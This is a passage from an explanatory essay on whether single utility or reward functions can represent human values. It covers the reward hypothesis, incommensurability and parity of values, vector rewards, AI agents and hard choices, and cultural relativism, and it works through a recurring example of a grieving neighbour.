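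Russell replied that nobody he knew of working on AI alignment wanted to put a single universal set of values into machines. He cited his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer and treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle, a machine could learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell prefers the word "preferences" because "values" suggests moral principles, whereas he means how desirable people find anything "from pizza to paradise".

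Gardels had concluded that alignment must recognise plural belief systems and "incommensurate cultural sensibilities". Russell did not disagree, but he thought this was far from impossible to handle. He imagined a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. If an action affected only Chinese people, the AI's choice would reflect what Russell called their "supposed" communitarian values, and if it affected only Americans, their "supposed" individualism. The AI would follow the same rule in both cases.

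This is a good answer to the objection that one rule must treat everyone alike. It works less well when an action affects people who disagree, because the utility theorem gives each person a scale with its own zero and unit. Suppose the visitor finds a cheerful man and a grieving one in the same room. By the earlier ratings, a joke totals 9 + 1 = 10 and sympathy 4 + 8 = 12. If she doubles the cheerful man's numbers, his preferences stay the same, but the joke now totals 19 and sympathy 16. The theorem doesn't determine which scale to use for him. Russell grants that such cases require trade-offs, but adding up utilities already assumes how much weight to give each person's preferences.

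Russell also limits what preferences can justify. If someone's religious belief requires killing you, he says, your right to life always takes precedence, so there is an upper bound on the weight such a belief can have. A simple sum of utilities has no such bound, because if enough believers wanted the killing strongly enough, their utilities would outweigh the victim's. Russell therefore needs a further rule about which preferences count, or how much.

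### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask what a goal must be like for this to be true. They define a goal as a set of preferences among *histories* (sequences of what an agent observes and does) and among lotteries over them.

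If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, some reward fits them, provided that the reward may depend on the whole history so far. The utility theorem gives every history *h* a value *u*(*h*). The reward for a new event *t* is then the amount by which it changes that value:

*r* = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*).

When the agent adds up its rewards, the intermediate values cancel and leave the value of the whole history. A reward like this could reflect every conversation the visitor and her neighbour have had. But to calculate it, someone would have to remember them all, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources may not be able to.

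Most practical systems use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies a fifth axiom as well. Suppose someone prefers future A to future B. If the same event *t* comes before both, her preference for A must shrink by some factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, or stay the same. The values then obey the rule

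*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

An earlier event can therefore weaken or erase a preference between two futures, but never reverse it. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) express much the same idea more simply with an axiom they call *memorylessness*. It requires a person to rank two futures in the same order whatever came before.

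The visitor's goal can easily break this rule. A joke is better than sympathy if the neighbour says at the door that he is sick of long faces, but sympathy is better if he says that he hasn't slept since the funeral. A reward that depends only on her next act cannot fit both cases. But if she remembers his remark, a joke after the remark about sleep and a joke after the remark about long faces are different events, and each can have its own reward. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for one of the goals that break the fifth axiom.

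Other goals break one of the first four axioms, and remembering more does not fix this. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when a goal includes a limit on an average. Suppose the visitor wants to cause as much amusement as possible while keeping her average offence at or below 1 point. A joke brings 10 points of amusement and 2 of offence, sympathy brings 1 of each, and leaving flowers brings neither. The joke alone exceeds the limit, so she prefers sympathy.

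Now she has to toss a coin and leave flowers if it lands tails. If she jokes on heads, she averages 5 points of amusement and 1 of offence, which is within the limit. If she offers sympathy on heads, she averages half a point of each. She now prefers the joke, so she has violated independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. Someone who finds the visitor's aim sensible could instead conclude that independence is too strict.

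Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including logical formulas and rewards with several parts. None was both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. For example, an arbitrary function from whole histories to numbers is still a scalar measure and can express far more than a Markov reward, but they consider such functions generally intractable. In practice, an engineer may therefore have to leave out context that a single number could have represented.

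In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point to a limit that better memory and faster computers would not remove. Completeness requires that, for any two experiences, either one is better or both are equally good, so a reward function cannot express goals that treat some experiences as incomparable or incommensurable. Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same "currency". Giving both the same number would still compare them, because it would rank them as equally good. Abel and colleagues do not propose abandoning rewards, but they want researchers to recognize what is lost by using rewards and to be open to other ways of describing goals.

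### The charge of emptiness

Critics suspect that a function can fit any behaviour, because it can take anything as an input. The student's preferences, for example, are no longer circular if "Yale when I could have had Stanford" and "Yale when I could have had Princeton" count as different outcomes. A defender can treat Allais's puzzle the same way. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune brings regret, so the defender can give that outcome a lower value than winning nothing when every option was risky.

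If every apparent violation can be explained away like this, the axioms rule nothing out. After every mistake, the visitor could likewise find a new fact about the man she had offended and add it to her function. She would never have to admit that the function was wrong, even though it had not helped her avoid any of the mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two responses. Some philosophers restrict how people may describe outcomes. They might require a description to explain many of a person's choices simply, for instance, or to draw only distinctions that a reasonable person could care about. Others accept that no one's choices could violate the theory, and treat it as a way of organising what a person wants and believes.

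Only the first response helps someone who wants advice. The visitor's formulas make claims that could be false. They have two inputs, so they imply that two men in the same mood, from families with the same customs, should get the same treatment. They also imply that sympathy is always better than a joke for someone in deep grief. The widows who were grateful when friends joked with them are evidence against this.

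Every added input makes the function harder to test. Ten yes-or-no questions about the neighbour distinguish 1,024 kinds of visit, and twenty distinguish 1,048,576. If the function can give any answer for each kind, then she learns nothing about the others from a visit of one kind, and she will never make most kinds of visit even once. She can use her own formulas in a new case because they assume that mood makes the same difference in every family. That assumption may be wrong, but without one like it she would have no guidance for new cases.

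### Who decides which inputs count

Even if the visitor fixes her inputs in advance, someone has to choose them and decide how much each one matters. In her formula for the joke, breaking a family's custom subtracts 6 points. If it subtracted only 4, joking with a cheerful man from a strict family would score 5 and sympathy would score 4, so she would joke. The man might want her to and his mother might be appalled, and the form of the formula doesn't determine whose wishes should set the number.

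Someone must also decide which facts belong in the measure. Suppose that, by local custom, widows receive less comfort in their grief than widowers do. A function could take the mourner's sex as an input as easily as the mourner's mood. Whether it should is a moral question, and anyone who wrote the custom into the measure would be taking a side.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a framework that makes such decisions explicit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they represent preferences as depending on the properties a person sees in each option, and they separate properties of the option itself from properties of the context. A theorist can then state which properties are legitimate reasons for a preference. Someone still has to make that decision, but critics can see it and dispute it.

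In his reply to Gardels, Russell says that conflicting preferences force trade-offs on anyone who has to choose, whether a machine, a company, the United Nations or God. He is right that this difficulty isn't limited to single measures. A visitor who refuses to use numbers still has to choose between pleasing the son and respecting the mother. Russell's own proposal also leaves less for designers to decide, since machines would learn from people what they care about. But even a machine that knew the son's and the mother's preferences perfectly would need a rule for how much each person's preferences count in that house.

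## The view that some values have no common measure

One person's values can conflict, just as a son and his mother may want different things. Suppose the neighbour wants to mark his brother's birthday, the first since his brother died. He could hold a lively feast with music and old stories, or a quiet evening with candles and a few relatives. His family's customs allow both, he knows his mood, and he can predict how either occasion would go. The feast would bring more cheer, but the evening would honour his brother more fully. He can't say that either would be better, and he doesn't think they would be equally good.

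No function of the form V(*a*, *m*, *c*) can represent this judgement. Once the act, the mood and the customs are fixed, the function gives each occasion one number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A visitor who misjudges a joke lacks a fact that could be added as an input. But the neighbour may lack no fact, and if his judgement is correct, a function with more inputs would still be wrong about the feast and the evening.

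### Values without a scale, options without a ranking

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, reads this as a claim about the values themselves, not about human ignorance or irrationality. On this reading, there are no correct weights to discover, and some conflicts cannot be resolved without losing something important. Berlin thought the conflicting values were all genuine, whatever a particular culture thinks of them, so he was not a relativist.

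Spizzirri concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This conclusion needs a further premise, because options can be ranked even when the values they contain have no common scale. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in the New Statesman (2021) that the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn child share no scale of units. Many parents would still say which is greater. The neighbour may have no unit for comparing cheer with honour, but he would choose a splendid feast over a quiet evening at which his relatives quarrelled.

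Authors use different words for these two ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some writers call things incommensurable when we can rank them but can't say how much better one is, while others reserve the word for things we can't even rank. It is clearest to call *values* incommensurable when they have no common scale, and to call *options* incomparable when no comparison between them holds.

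Options must also be compared in some particular respect. The feast is clearly better for cheer, and the evening may be clearly cheaper, but the neighbour struggles to say which would be the better way to mark the day, all things considered.

### Priorities that no single number can represent

The philosopher James Griffin described two ways one value can outrank another without an exchange rate between them. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. *Discontinuity* is weaker, and can hold when a large enough amount of one value outranks any amount of the other but a small amount does not.

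A scalar measure can represent some discontinuities. Brentano's symphony can outrank any number of cigars if each further cigar adds less than the one before. Trumping, where one value takes strict priority over another, is harder to represent. If honour and cheer can each take any value from 0 to 10, including fractions, and the neighbour always prefers more honour and uses cheer only to break ties, he can rank every pair of occasions. But the economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no function can represent such a ranking with ordinary numbers.

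The proof starts by supposing that some function *u* does represent it.

1. Take any level of honour *h*, and compare an occasion that has no cheer with one that has 10 points of it. The second is better, so *u*(*h*, 10) is greater than *u*(*h*, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. Gaps for different levels of honour never overlap, because every occasion with more honour scores above every occasion with less.
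3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Choose one from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, each level of honour gets a different fraction.
4. All the fractions can go in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every number from 0 to 10. There are therefore more levels of honour than fractions, which contradicts step 3.

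The proof requires honour to vary continuously. If the neighbour awards honour only in whole marks, the formula 11 × honour + cheer reproduces his ranking, because one mark of honour adds 11 points and cheer never adds more than 10. If he uses two decimal places, the weight on honour must be above 1,000. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so an engineer can in principle find a large enough weight.

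Such a formula can still fail when outcomes are uncertain. If marks are whole numbers, an occasion sure to have 5 points of honour and 10 of cheer scores 65 (11 × 5 + 10). An occasion with no cheer, 5 points of honour and a 1 percent chance of a sixth scores 55.11 on average (11 × 5.01). Someone who gives average honour strict priority over cheer would choose the second, but the first scores higher.

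Two numbers can represent some preferences that a single number cannot. The neighbour can compare honour first and consider cheer only if honour is equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recommend these *lexicographic* utilities for machines that must give one kind of instruction absolute priority over another.

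Few people would want so strict a priority at a birthday. The neighbour would have to give up all the cheer of the feast to light one more candle if it honoured his brother even slightly. Under a strict priority he would know exactly what to do, so his actual difficulty is different.

### The small-improvement argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slight improvement to the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Chang calls this pattern of reasoning the *small-improvement argument*. Applied to the birthday, it runs as follows:

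1. The feast is neither better nor worse than the quiet evening.
2. The same feast with a slightly better fiddler is better than the feast as planned.
3. The feast with the better fiddler is still not better than the quiet evening.
4. Therefore the feast and the quiet evening are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the feast would also be better than the evening, which contradicts step 3.

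By steps 1 and 4, the feast is neither better nor worse than the evening, nor equally good. No assignment of scores fits this pattern. If neither occasion scores higher, both must have the same score, say 7. If the fiddler adds a tenth of a point, the improved feast scores 7.1, which is higher than the evening's score.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, and he thought that refusing some comparisons is part of having certain relationships. People offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant. Raz thought that people who would make the trade had chosen a life that might be fulfilling but left them incapable of companionship. He did not say that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions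 a person takes part in.

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks the options can still be compared. She calls them *on a par* and considers parity a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but it would be odd to say that their creativity can't be compared.

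She supports this by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor because he is clearly more creative. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The neighbour could reason the same way by imagining feasts, each slightly worse than the one before, until he reached one plainly worse than the quiet evening.

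The claim about small differences is the weak point. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough of them does. A defender of Raz can say that comparability fades in the same way, with no single step at which it disappears.

Griffin and the British philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that such options are *roughly equal*. In Parfit's example, a novelist and a poet compete for a prize, and neither deserves it more. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but not necessarily better than the novelist. Parfit thought this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts. His view has the same consequence for a scalar measure as Chang's, since two equal numbers are exactly equal.

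### Vagueness, ignorance and the evidence of choice

The philosopher John Broome thinks that apparent cases of incomparability are actually vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. If so, it could be neither true nor false that the feast is better than the evening, but the small-improvement argument requires it to be false.

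Broome also argues that vagueness is incompatible with incomparability. Suppose we compare the quiet evening with each of a long series of feasts, from dreadful to magnificent. If some feasts in the middle are incomparable with the evening, the boundary between them and the better feasts should be vague. Just above the middle, then, there should be feasts for which it is false that the evening is better but unsettled whether the feast is better. Broome's *collapsing principle* rules this out: if it is false that the evening is better, and not false that the feast is better, then it is true that the feast is better. Since the boundary is surely vague, he rejects the idea that the feasts in the middle are incomparable with the evening.

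According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have published many counterexamples to this principle, which weakens Broome's positive argument. His diagnosis could be right even if the principle is wrong, since he needs only borderline cases of "better than", which surely exist. If he is right, a scalar measure is less inaccurate than its critics claim. The neighbour could settle the vague comparison by giving honour a precise weight, but he could not call that weight the correct one, because other weights would have been just as acceptable.

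Another reply is that one occasion is better, or the two are exactly equal, and he doesn't know which. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues against this with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang says the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. But a student who knew all the consequences might still not know how much each one mattered, so the example rules out only ignorance of the consequences as the reason the choice is hard.

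A better way to test this reply is to ask whether the small improvement changes a person's choice. Suppose the neighbour thinks that either occasion is equally likely to be the better one, by the same margin. A better fiddler should then lead him to choose the feast, just as an extra coin in one of two closed boxes should lead him to choose that box if he thought each equally likely to hold more money. If the better fiddler doesn't change his choice, simple ignorance of this kind isn't the explanation. But he might be too unsure even to judge the chances equal, and then the improvement need not change his choice.

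Defenders of scalar measures also argue that whatever the neighbour does on the birthday will reveal how he trades honour against cheer. Wang replies that the economic theory behind this claim assumes that people either prefer one option or are indifferent, so a choice can't be evidence for that assumption. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona would make the same booking whether she already preferred Lisbon, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference only after thinking it over.

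People who compare pairs of answers to train a reward model usually have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time. A machine designed on the assumption that she always has a preference will then treat her choices as irrational.

Flanigan and Si (2026) propose letting people report that they can't decide in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They distinguish conflict from indifference. A person may be torn about whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers, and she may have no view on whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Forcing her to choose hides both states. In their simulations, errors were large by some measures when simulated people resolved their indecision in ways that did not match the learning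 program's assumptions. The program needed considerably fewer questions when they could report their indecision. Real people may report it less reliably, and Wang doubts that most could tell incomparability from uncertainty or indifference.

### Choosing without a ranking

If the neighbour can't rank the feast and the evening, he still needs some way to choose. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished *optimisation*, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from *maximisation*, which requires only that no other option be better. Neither occasion is optimal, but both meet the requirement for maximisation, so he may choose either.

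That freedom can leave him worse off if he keeps changing his mind. Suppose he has booked the feast with the better fiddler. Sen's rule allows him to swap it for the quiet evening, and later to swap the evening for the feast with the ordinary fiddler. He would then have a worse version of what he started with, although neither swap was for something worse. Broome answers that people may change their minds if they disown their earlier choice, and that their position is puzzling only if they endorse both choices at once.

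The philosopher Caspar Hare found a harder case involving chance. Suppose the neighbour has two plans, a coin toss decides each one, and cake would slightly improve either occasion.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Feast with cake | Quiet evening with cake |
| Plan Y | Quiet evening | Feast |

Plan X seems better, since it gives him the same chances of a feast and an evening, with cake added to both. But if the coin lands heads, the feast with cake is not better than the quiet evening, and if it lands tails, the evening with cake is not better than the feast. Hare thinks plan X is the right choice. Anyone who agrees has to explain how plan X can be better than plan Y when it turns out no better on either result. With a scalar measure the puzzle doesn't arise, because the cake raises the plan's average value.

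### Lists in place of a single number

Engineers who don't want to merge several aims can give each option a list of scores, known as a *vector*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates form the *Pareto set*. Here are four occasions with invented scores:

| | Cheer | Honour |
|---|---|---|
| Feast | 9 | 1 |
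| Quiet evening | 1 | 9 |
| Supper with stories | 4 | 4 |
| Feast in the rain | 7 | 1 |

The feast dominates the feast in the rain. None of the other three dominates another, so together they make up the Pareto set.

The supper never has the highest weighted sum. If cheer has weight *w* and honour has weight 1 − *w*, the feast scores 1 + 8*w*, the quiet evening scores 9 − 8*w*, and the supper scores 4. When *w* is one half, the feast and the evening both score 5, and at any other weight one of them scores more. On a graph of cheer against honour, the supper lies below the straight line from the feast to the evening, in what mathematicians call a concave part of the set.

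The neighbour might well want the supper because it is the only one of the three with a reasonable amount of both. If he instead scores each occasion by the lower of its two numbers, he will choose the supper, which gets 4 while the others get 1. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but not against single numbers in general.

That rule, which rewards only the lower of the two scores, is awkward for an agent that adds up rewards as it goes. Suppose an hour of stories brings 5 points of cheer and none of honour, and an hour of silence brings 5 points of honour and none of cheer. Each hour earns a reward of zero, so the total is zero, even though the two hours together bring 5 points of each. A reward based on everything that has happened so far could get this right, but the agent would need to keep track of both totals.

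In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for vector rewards, citing the limits of weighted sums and the problem of strict priorities. They were replying to four researchers who had claimed that maximising a single reward was enough to produce every kind of intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that learns about each aim separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change, and that people can see which aim it sacrificed when it makes a mistake.

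They also argue from biology that animals seek food, water, company and relief from pain, and that the value of food recorded in the brain rises when an animal is hungry. Even if the brain has something like a common currency, they say, the exchange rates vary with context. This is good evidence against fixed weights, but a context-dependent function can take hunger or grief as an input. Their stronger argument is the practical one that an overseer can inspect and change a trade-off more easily when the aims remain separate.

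Spizzirri argues, however, that a machine with a Pareto set must still choose one option when it acts. It can apply a hidden weighting, which brings back the common measure. It can choose arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks abandons the claim to follow human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

Choosing from the set does not always imply a weighting. If the neighbour picks the supper, no weighted sum explains his choice, and if he tosses a coin between the feast and the evening, he has not decided how much cheer a point of honour is worth. Spizzirri's objection is stronger against a machine that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times by the same rule, because its designers have fixed a trade-off in practice, even if they believe no correct one exists.

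People don't have to judge every case separately, though. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances reduces regional inequality, but the longer transport increases the risk to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, including one that ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They identified the policies in the Pareto set and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once policymakers choose, a computer can rank the patients for each new liver. This makes human judgement practical on a large scale, but each policy still contains a fixed trade-off.

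### Machines that cannot tell when a choice is hard

Wang calls a choice *hard* when neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Chang uses the term more narrowly, only for options on a par. Wang argues that current AI agents face two problems with hard choices. The *identification problem* is that they can't tell when a choice is hard. The *resolution problem* is that even if they could, they couldn't settle it as a person can.

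A weighted sum never marks a choice as hard, because it always produces a winner or a tie. The Pareto set doesn't identify hard choices either, because it also contains options that are easy to rank. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be in the set if one of the aims is to eat cake, but nobody would hesitate between them. An agent's uncertainty isn't a reliable sign either. If an agent gives two options an even chance of being chosen, they may be hard to compare, but they may also be equally good, or the agent may lack information.

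Wang thinks this matters most when people have agreed on their values but no exact weights are correct. If experts agreed that a choice was hard, a machine that confidently ranked the options would contradict all of them. Wang adds that people may be reluctant to trust an agent that never treats a choice as hard, and that people's choices can't reveal their values when they have no preference.

Language models complicate the argument because they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang thinks they are predicting what a person would say rather than weighing the options, though this is open to dispute. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that leading models systematically failed at a related task, distinguishing preference problems that had a definite answer from those that did not. The problems without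 a definite answer lacked either information or a solution, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle options on a par.

Wang suggests addressing the identification problem with a group of scoring functions that differ in their weights. The suggestion draws on a proposal by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that a comparison fails when it is permissible to prefer either option. The agent prefers an option if all the functions favour it, and is indifferent if they all score the options equally. If the functions disagree, the choice is hard.

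Suppose the neighbour thinks any weight for cheer from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. At 0.4, the feast scores 4.2 and the quiet evening 5.8. At 0.6, the scores are reversed, so the choice is hard. If a better fiddler raises the feast's cheer from 9 to 9.5, the feast scores 4.4 at the lower weight and 6.1 at the higher one. Both scores improve, but the feast still beats the evening only at the higher weight. This reproduces the small-improvement argument using only ordinary numbers. A large enough improvement would make the feast score higher than the evening at both weights.

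The method still has the fault of weighted sums. At every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the supper scores less than both the feast and the quiet evening, so the method would rule it out. Including other kinds of function, such as one that scores an occasion by the lower of its two numbers, would avoid this. Someone also has to decide which weights are reasonable, and a range that ends at exactly 0.6 is more precise than most people's views. Wang offers the method as a conceptual sketch and does not test it.

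The resolution problem arises after a machine has recognised a hard choice. Sartre's student could think about what kind of person he wanted to be and come to prefer one option. Wang argues that this differs from tossing a coin because his aims change as he deliberates. Some AI systems can modify their own rewards to a limited extent, but only within frameworks that people have designed. Wang takes it as fact, without claiming to prove it, that current agents can't revise their aims as independently as people do. Giving them this ability could be dangerous because they may change their aims in ways nobody wanted, and Wang leaves open whether it would be worth the risk.

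### Returning hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. She says that, considering only the options themselves, tossing a coin is always permissible when they are incomparable, when it is vague which is better, or when the chooser is uncertain, but never when they are on a par. In that last case, she thinks outside considerations such as saving time might justify it. Wang disagrees, arguing that a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

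Chang believes that people can settle a hard choice by *committing* to an option. When the existing reasons do not decide between the options, committing to one creates a new reason to choose it. If the neighbour commits to the quiet evening, he has more reason to hold it than the feast, and a reason not to keep switching between them. In her view, a machine cannot make this commitment for him.

The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project in which Chang and her colleagues are trying to build systems of this kind. In recruitment, for example, a program would apply set criteria until two candidates were on a par. It would then prompt the hiring committee to say which values mattered most in that case, and the answer would also affect how the program worked in future. The project ran for one year and used simplified "toy" models, so it can't show how well the approach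 would work in a large organisation.

In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that fixing the problem will be expensive and requires fundamentally changing how AI systems are built. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she also argued that systems should process facts about value directly instead of relying on substitutes that are not themselves values, and that such systems would have to be "small".

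Hard decisions would also take up people's time. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 2 percent are hard. If each takes a person five minutes, the 200 hard ones require almost 17 hours of work every day. Some decisions can't wait even five minutes. Wang points out that driving may involve many hard choices, and that a self-driving car that handed them all to its passenger would be pointless and dangerous. Wang expects similar problems in financial trading, health care and war.

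Cherwell's interviewer asked Chang whether this mattered much, given that machines would still decide the easy cases well. She compared relying on machines to letting well-meaning parents choose one's career and spouse. The parents may choose well, but their child gives up part of the ability to shape a life. Her comparison gives the neighbour a persuasive reason to make his own choice between the feast and the evening. It applies less clearly to a car's route or a patient's place on a transplant list, which the person affected would not normally decide.

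Returning a choice is also most useful when the machine has correctly identified why the choice is hard. If the neighbour doesn't know which occasion would be better, he needs more information, perhaps about what his brother would have wanted. If "better" is vague, he can settle on a more precise meaning. If the two are on a par, Chang would have him commit to one. He may hesitate in the same way in all three cases, so a machine that observed only his hesitation could not determine which kind of help to offer.

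## Whether cultures differ in what they value

The neighbour found it hard to choose between a feast and a quiet evening even when only his own values were involved. Suppose he invites his brother's widow and her relatives, who come from another culture. His family thinks a funny story about the dead brother is good because it comforts people, while her family thinks laughter dishonours him, whether or not anybody minds. If the two families want the same things and differ only in custom or belief, we can use a single measure that takes local facts as inputs to advise them both.

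If two families differ in what they ultimately value, a function can still store a separate rule for each. But a story told to both at once needs one overall score, and whoever sets that score needs a reason that doesn't simply favor one family.

### Three claims called relativism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines *descriptive* relativism as the factual claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that their disagreements are much more significant than their agreements. *Metaethical* relativism is the view that moral truth or justification is relative to a group, so "polygamy is wrong" could be true relative to one society and false relative to another. *Normative* relativism is a view about how people should act, usually that they should not interfere with those whose moral views differ from theirs when reasoning can't settle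 the matter.

Descriptive relativism does not imply metaethical relativism, because one side of a disagreement may be mistaken. The philosopher David Wong accepts this, although he is a relativist. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues that no single morality is the true or most justified one. But he also says that people can disagree about a question that has one correct answer, because they lack evidence, interpret it differently or have a motive to ignore it. For example, someone who has done well in life may remember the obstacles he overcame but forget the people who helped him, and so believe that everyone is solely responsible for what they achieve.

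A metaethical relativist has to show that her view explains moral disagreement better than the alternatives do. Even if no reasoning could resolve a disagreement, a sceptic could conclude that nobody knows the moral truth, and others could conclude that moral judgements are neither true nor false.

Tolerance doesn't follow from relativism either. If all moral truths are relative, then "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in a society whose moral code requires converting its neighbours. Wong once proposed adding a principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them, supposing they were rational and well informed. If they had no reason, given their values, to accept our justification, we would have to leave them alone. But the added principle is already a principle of tolerance, and people who reject it have no reason to accept the argument.

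### One goal and many means

A *universalist* believes that there is a single true or most justified morality, but need not expect people to behave alike everywhere. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, gives the example of two drivers, one in England who ought to keep left and one in France who ought to keep right. Both may be following the same principle of driving on the side that law and custom require. Customs about politeness, property and family duties can work the same way.

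A universalist can also explain some disagreements by differences in belief, such as the Balinese belief that tears harm the dead. But someone designing a measure that scores weeping by its effects on everyone, including the dead, would still have to decide whether tears can harm the dead. If the designer decides they can't, advice based on the measure will rely on a belief that Balinese mourners reject, even though the measure reflects their values.

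Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's reply that such explanations fit some disagreements but not others. His examples are disagreements about whether it is right to eat animals, the moral status of a foetus, and whether one may sacrifice an innocent person for the sake of a hundred others. Two people can agree about how a foetus develops and still disagree about abortion. A universalist may suspect a hidden difference in belief, perhaps about the soul, but she has to find it in each case, because the mere possibility of one does not show that they share basic values.

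### A list of capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the *capabilities approach*, which judges how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. In Sen's terms, a person's *functionings* are the things she does and is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life, and her *capability* is the range of functionings open to her. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has greater capability because she could choose to eat.

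The capability approach takes differences between people into account from the start. A person who uses a wheelchair may need more money to get around a city than a person who walks, so equal incomes would leave them with unequal capabilities.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living in relation to other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks every society owes each citizen at least a threshold level of all ten. The entry on emotions includes being able to grieve but doesn't prescribe how, so the neighbour's family can exercise this capability by telling stories and the widow's by keeping silent.

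Nussbaum calls this *multiple realisability*. One of her examples is freedom of speech. Germany bans some antisemitic speech that the United States protects, and she thinks each policy may be right given that country's history.

Sen declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He thought the choice of capabilities and their weights should depend on what the list is for and on public discussion.

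Nussbaum's list only partly helps someone who wants a single measure. It applies everywhere, but she denies that a large amount of one capability can make up for falling below the threshold in another, so a society could have a high total and still fail its citizens. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to create, does combine life expectancy, education and income into one number, so a country's score can stay the same if incomes rise while schooling declines.

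A list that everyone can accept may be too vague to settle a dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a 1993 essay by Nussbaum. She began from experiences common to all societies, such as fear and bodily appetite, and matched each with a virtue. Everyone has bodily appetites, but some traditions admire strict self-denial and others welcome pleasure. Nussbaum conceded that more than one conception of a virtue may be correct, and that the right one may depend on a community's practices. Similarly, her later list would protect both families' ability to grieve, but the neighbour could not use it to decide whether to tell the story.

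### Wanting only what one can get

Russell proposes that a machine learn what each person prefers, which seems to avoid the need for a list. Sen and Nussbaum object that people's wishes may shrink to fit their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated such *adaptive preferences* with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be content with very little. He cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Sen thought the widows had come to accept their condition, not that they were healthier. These reports concern health rather than preferences, so they support his point only indirectly, but a government that relied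 on them would have misdirected its medical care.

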